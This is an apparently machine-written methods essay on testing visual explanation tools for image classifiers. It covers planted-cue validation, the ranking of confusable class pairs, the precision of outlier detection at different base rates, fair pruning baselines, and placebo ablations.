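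Suppose that people using tool A name the planted cue in 16 of the 20 faulty networks, but also report a fault in 14 of the 20 sound ones. With tool B, the figures are 12 and 2. Tool A misses fewer faults, but almost half of its 30 reports are false alarms, compared with 2 of 14 for tool B. A hospital might still prefer A if a missed fault could harm patients, while a company that retrains a network after every report would probably prefer B. In a study without sound networks, A would have ranked first. Twenty faulty networks also give an imprecise estimate, since B's 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. More participants would not solve this, because they would be looking at the same 20 faults.

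A network without a planted cue may still have learned a real one from its photographs, as ResNet-50 apparently did for "shovel" and snow. The researchers should therefore test any unexpected cue that a participant reports, for example by collecting new images that fit the description, as Johnson and colleagues did. They should count the report as a false alarm only if it fails this test.

The planted cue must also have one clear description. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation program trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers could only tell which by testing it on sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. If every X-ray with a tag is also slightly darker than the others, a participant who answers "darkness" may likewise be right. The researchers should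 prepare images with the tag alone and the darkness alone, and find out which one changes the prediction.

### Ranking half a million pairs

To test whether the tool finds problematic classes, researchers should have it rank pairs of classes before anyone sees the network's errors, then score the ranking on new images. PRISM's map flagged two of the ten possible pairs among its five canines, coyote with timber wolf and coyote with grey fox. A random guess would pick those two pairs only one time in 45, but the animals' coats alone would suggest them.

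Most of ImageNet's 499,500 pairs of classes will produce no errors. VGG-16 is 69% accurate, so it makes about 15,500 errors on the 50,000 validation images. Even if every error involved a different pair, a program that flagged nothing would still be correct for about 97% of pairs. A better measure than accuracy over pairs is the share of all errors that falls within the first 500 pairs of a ranking.

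The ranking by explanations should compete with at least three others:

- **Similar names.** The program ranks pairs by how close their names are in meaning, or by their distance in WordNet. This needs neither images nor a network.
- **Earlier errors.** The program counts confusions on a separate set of labelled images.
- **Second choices.** The program averages the probabilities that the network gives to the other classes. These can reveal that "coyote" came close even when the network correctly answered "timber wolf".

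Every method that uses images should get the same ones, and the researchers should vary the number. Bakken and colleagues used one image per class, then four. With four images for each of 1,000 classes, VGG-16 would make about 1,240 errors, too few for most confusable pairs to appear in a confusion matrix. Visual explanations have their best chance of beating the matrix when images are this scarce. With 25 images per class, and the other 25 kept for scoring, the matrix would be much harder to beat.

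A convincing test would score pairs with unrelated names separately, because any sensible method will put "sunglass" next to "sunglasses", while "groom" and "suit" are harder to predict from a list of names. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also argue that overlapping channels reveal problems a confusion matrix misses. To test this, the researchers could take only the pairs with no errors so far, rank them by overlap, and count the errors on harder photographs. The confusion matrix gives all these pairs a count of zero, so any success in predicting the new errors would show that overlap adds information. The network's second choices might still predict them just as well.

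### How many alerts are real

An outlier detector can look excellent in a benchmark and still waste most of its user's time. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 outliers, and the detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the normal images. It raises 90 correct alerts and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90/585, or 15%. In general,

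precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of outliers in the collection (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With d = 90% and f = 5%, precision depends heavily on p:

| Outliers in the collection | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it would be the same in all four rows. The base rate also makes "tiger cat" an unusually favourable example. If 23.8% of its images show tigers, the same detector would have a precision of about 85%.

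A precision of 15% may still be good enough for manual review. A person who checks all 585 alerts will find 90 outliers, while someone checking images at random would have to look at about 9,000 to find as many. But a program that deleted every flagged image would lose 495 good ones. The detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alerts to be correct at the same detection rate. Researchers should therefore state what the user will do with the alerts, and report precision at a base rate that fits that use.

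The three kinds of outlier need separate tests because each has a different known answer and a different simple rival:

| Kind | How to establish the answer | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | swap labels between similar classes, and have people check a sample of natural errors | confident disagreement between network and label |
| Atypical | have several people rate how typical each image is of its class | size of the object in the picture |
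| Out-of-distribution | add images of absent classes, both similar and very different | energy, Mahalanobis distance |

Swapping labels at random would make the first test too easy, because a wolf labelled "teapot" is much easier to spot than a wolf labelled "coyote". The researchers should also state whether the network trained on the wrong labels, since it may have learned to reproduce them. They should use one threshold for all three kinds, because a user doesn't know in advance which kind will turn up. When the aim is to correct labels, flagging an atypical but correctly labelled image should count as a false alarm.

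The best test would measure what happens after someone acts on the alerts. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Koh and Liang, who used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples and improved accuracy as a result. A test of PRISM or PCX could let people correct a fixed number of flagged labels, then retrain the network and compare its accuracy with that of a network whose labels they had checked at random.

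### The same number of filters, chosen four ways

Pruning papers often leave out the comparisons that would make their results meaningful. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers. More than a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The team then pruned over 800 networks under controlled conditions and found several ways in which a comparison can mislead:

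- **Chance.** In one case, accuracy was 0.88 with one random seed and 0.61 with another, although the method and the amount of pruning were the same.
- **The starting network.** The team trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates. On one copy, two pruning methods performed about equally. On the other, one of them was more accurate at high levels of pruning.
- **The measure of size.** On ResNet-18, ranking weights across the whole network gave higher accuracy than ranking them within each layer when the pruned networks had equal numbers of weights. The order reversed when they needed equal amounts of computation.

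Blalock and colleagues also found from published results that different ways of fine-tuning after pruning cause nearly as much variation as different pruning methods do.

A fair test would start from one trained network and remove the same number of filters from each layer in four ways, choosing them by visual explanation, by a score such as relevance, by the size of their weights, and at random. The researchers should measure accuracy before and after giving every version the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can hide a poor choice of filters. They should choose filters using one set of images and measure accuracy on another. Blalock and colleagues recommend testing at least five levels of pruning, such as making the network 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

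Testing several levels of pruning is especially important for the random baseline. The 81 papers suggest that many methods beat random pruning when they remove a lot, but not always when they remove a little, so a test with only light pruning might make every method look equally good. The comparison also depends on what is deleted. Mittal and colleagues found that deleting random filters did almost as well as other methods after fine-tuning, whereas Blalock and colleagues found that deleting random individual weights generally did worst.

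Testing whether people can choose filters to prune by looking at pictures needs a shortlist, since nobody will inspect all 4,224 filters of VGG-16. Many pictures will also be no help. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues cite a count by Molnar in which 193 of the 512 channels in one VGG layer were not interpretable, so a person would have little basis for judging over a third of them. In a practical design, researchers would give each participant the same shortlist of 40 filters, ask them to delete 20, and compare the results with random choices from that list. This would separate the person's contribution from that of the program that made the list. The student task in the ChannelExplorer study did not separate the two.

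The report should give accuracy for every class, because a plan that improves accuracy on "buildings" may reduce it on "mountain". It should also give the speed measured on a real device. Blalock and colleagues call the number of multiplications a loose proxy for speed, and they found that the counts reported for AlexNet differed by up to a factor of four between papers. If the goal is just a fast classifier, the baselines should also include a network with a more efficient design. The published results suggest that pruning usually helps less than switching to a better design, and that it helps most with inefficient networks. VGG-16, the most common choice for pruning experiments on ImageNet, may therefore make pruning look more valuable than it would be for a newer network.

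### Taking away the picture

Even if a tool passed these tests, its success might come from the numbers behind the picture. To find out, researchers should run an ablation, removing the picture while keeping the numbers and measuring what changes.

This is easy when an algorithm makes the decision. For VGG-16, PRISM represents each photograph as a 14 × 14 grid with three values per cell, or 588 numbers, before enlarging it into a picture. One could cluster the photographs by these numbers, then by the averages of the original 512 channels, and compare both clusterings with the one based on the finished colours. If all three clusterings predicted the network's errors equally well, the enlargement and the colours would have added nothing to the prediction.

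People can't read 588 numbers, so a fair comparison would give them the same information in a usable form. For validation, this could be a grid of photographs sorted by the network's score, which worked better than concept pictures in Sixt and colleagues' study. For problematic classes, it could be a ranked list of pairs, and for outliers, the flagged photographs with their scores. For pruning, it could be a table of each filter's sensitivity and its average activation for each class.

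The researchers could then assign people at random to four groups. The first would see only the network's predictions, the second would also see the numbers, and the third would see the picture as well. The fourth would see the same as the third, but with the picture replaced by a placebo computed from a different network. A placebo is useful because people may do better just from looking at the photographs for longer. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of what people understand, but its idea of comparing results with a meaningless explanation works here too.

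The placebo pictures have to look plausible. Participants might dismiss pictures from an untrained network as noise, so it would be better to use pictures from a sound network trained on the same classes. If participants shown these placebos found as many of the faulty network's planted cues as participants shown the real explanations, the content of the explanations would not have helped. Researchers should also record time and confidence, because a picture that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes people surer of wrong answers does harm.

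If the numbers alone worked as well as the visual explanations for pruning and outlier detection, a program could do both without anyone inspecting thousands of pictures. Validation would still need a person to decide whether a cue is legitimate, but a few sorted photographs might be enough for that.
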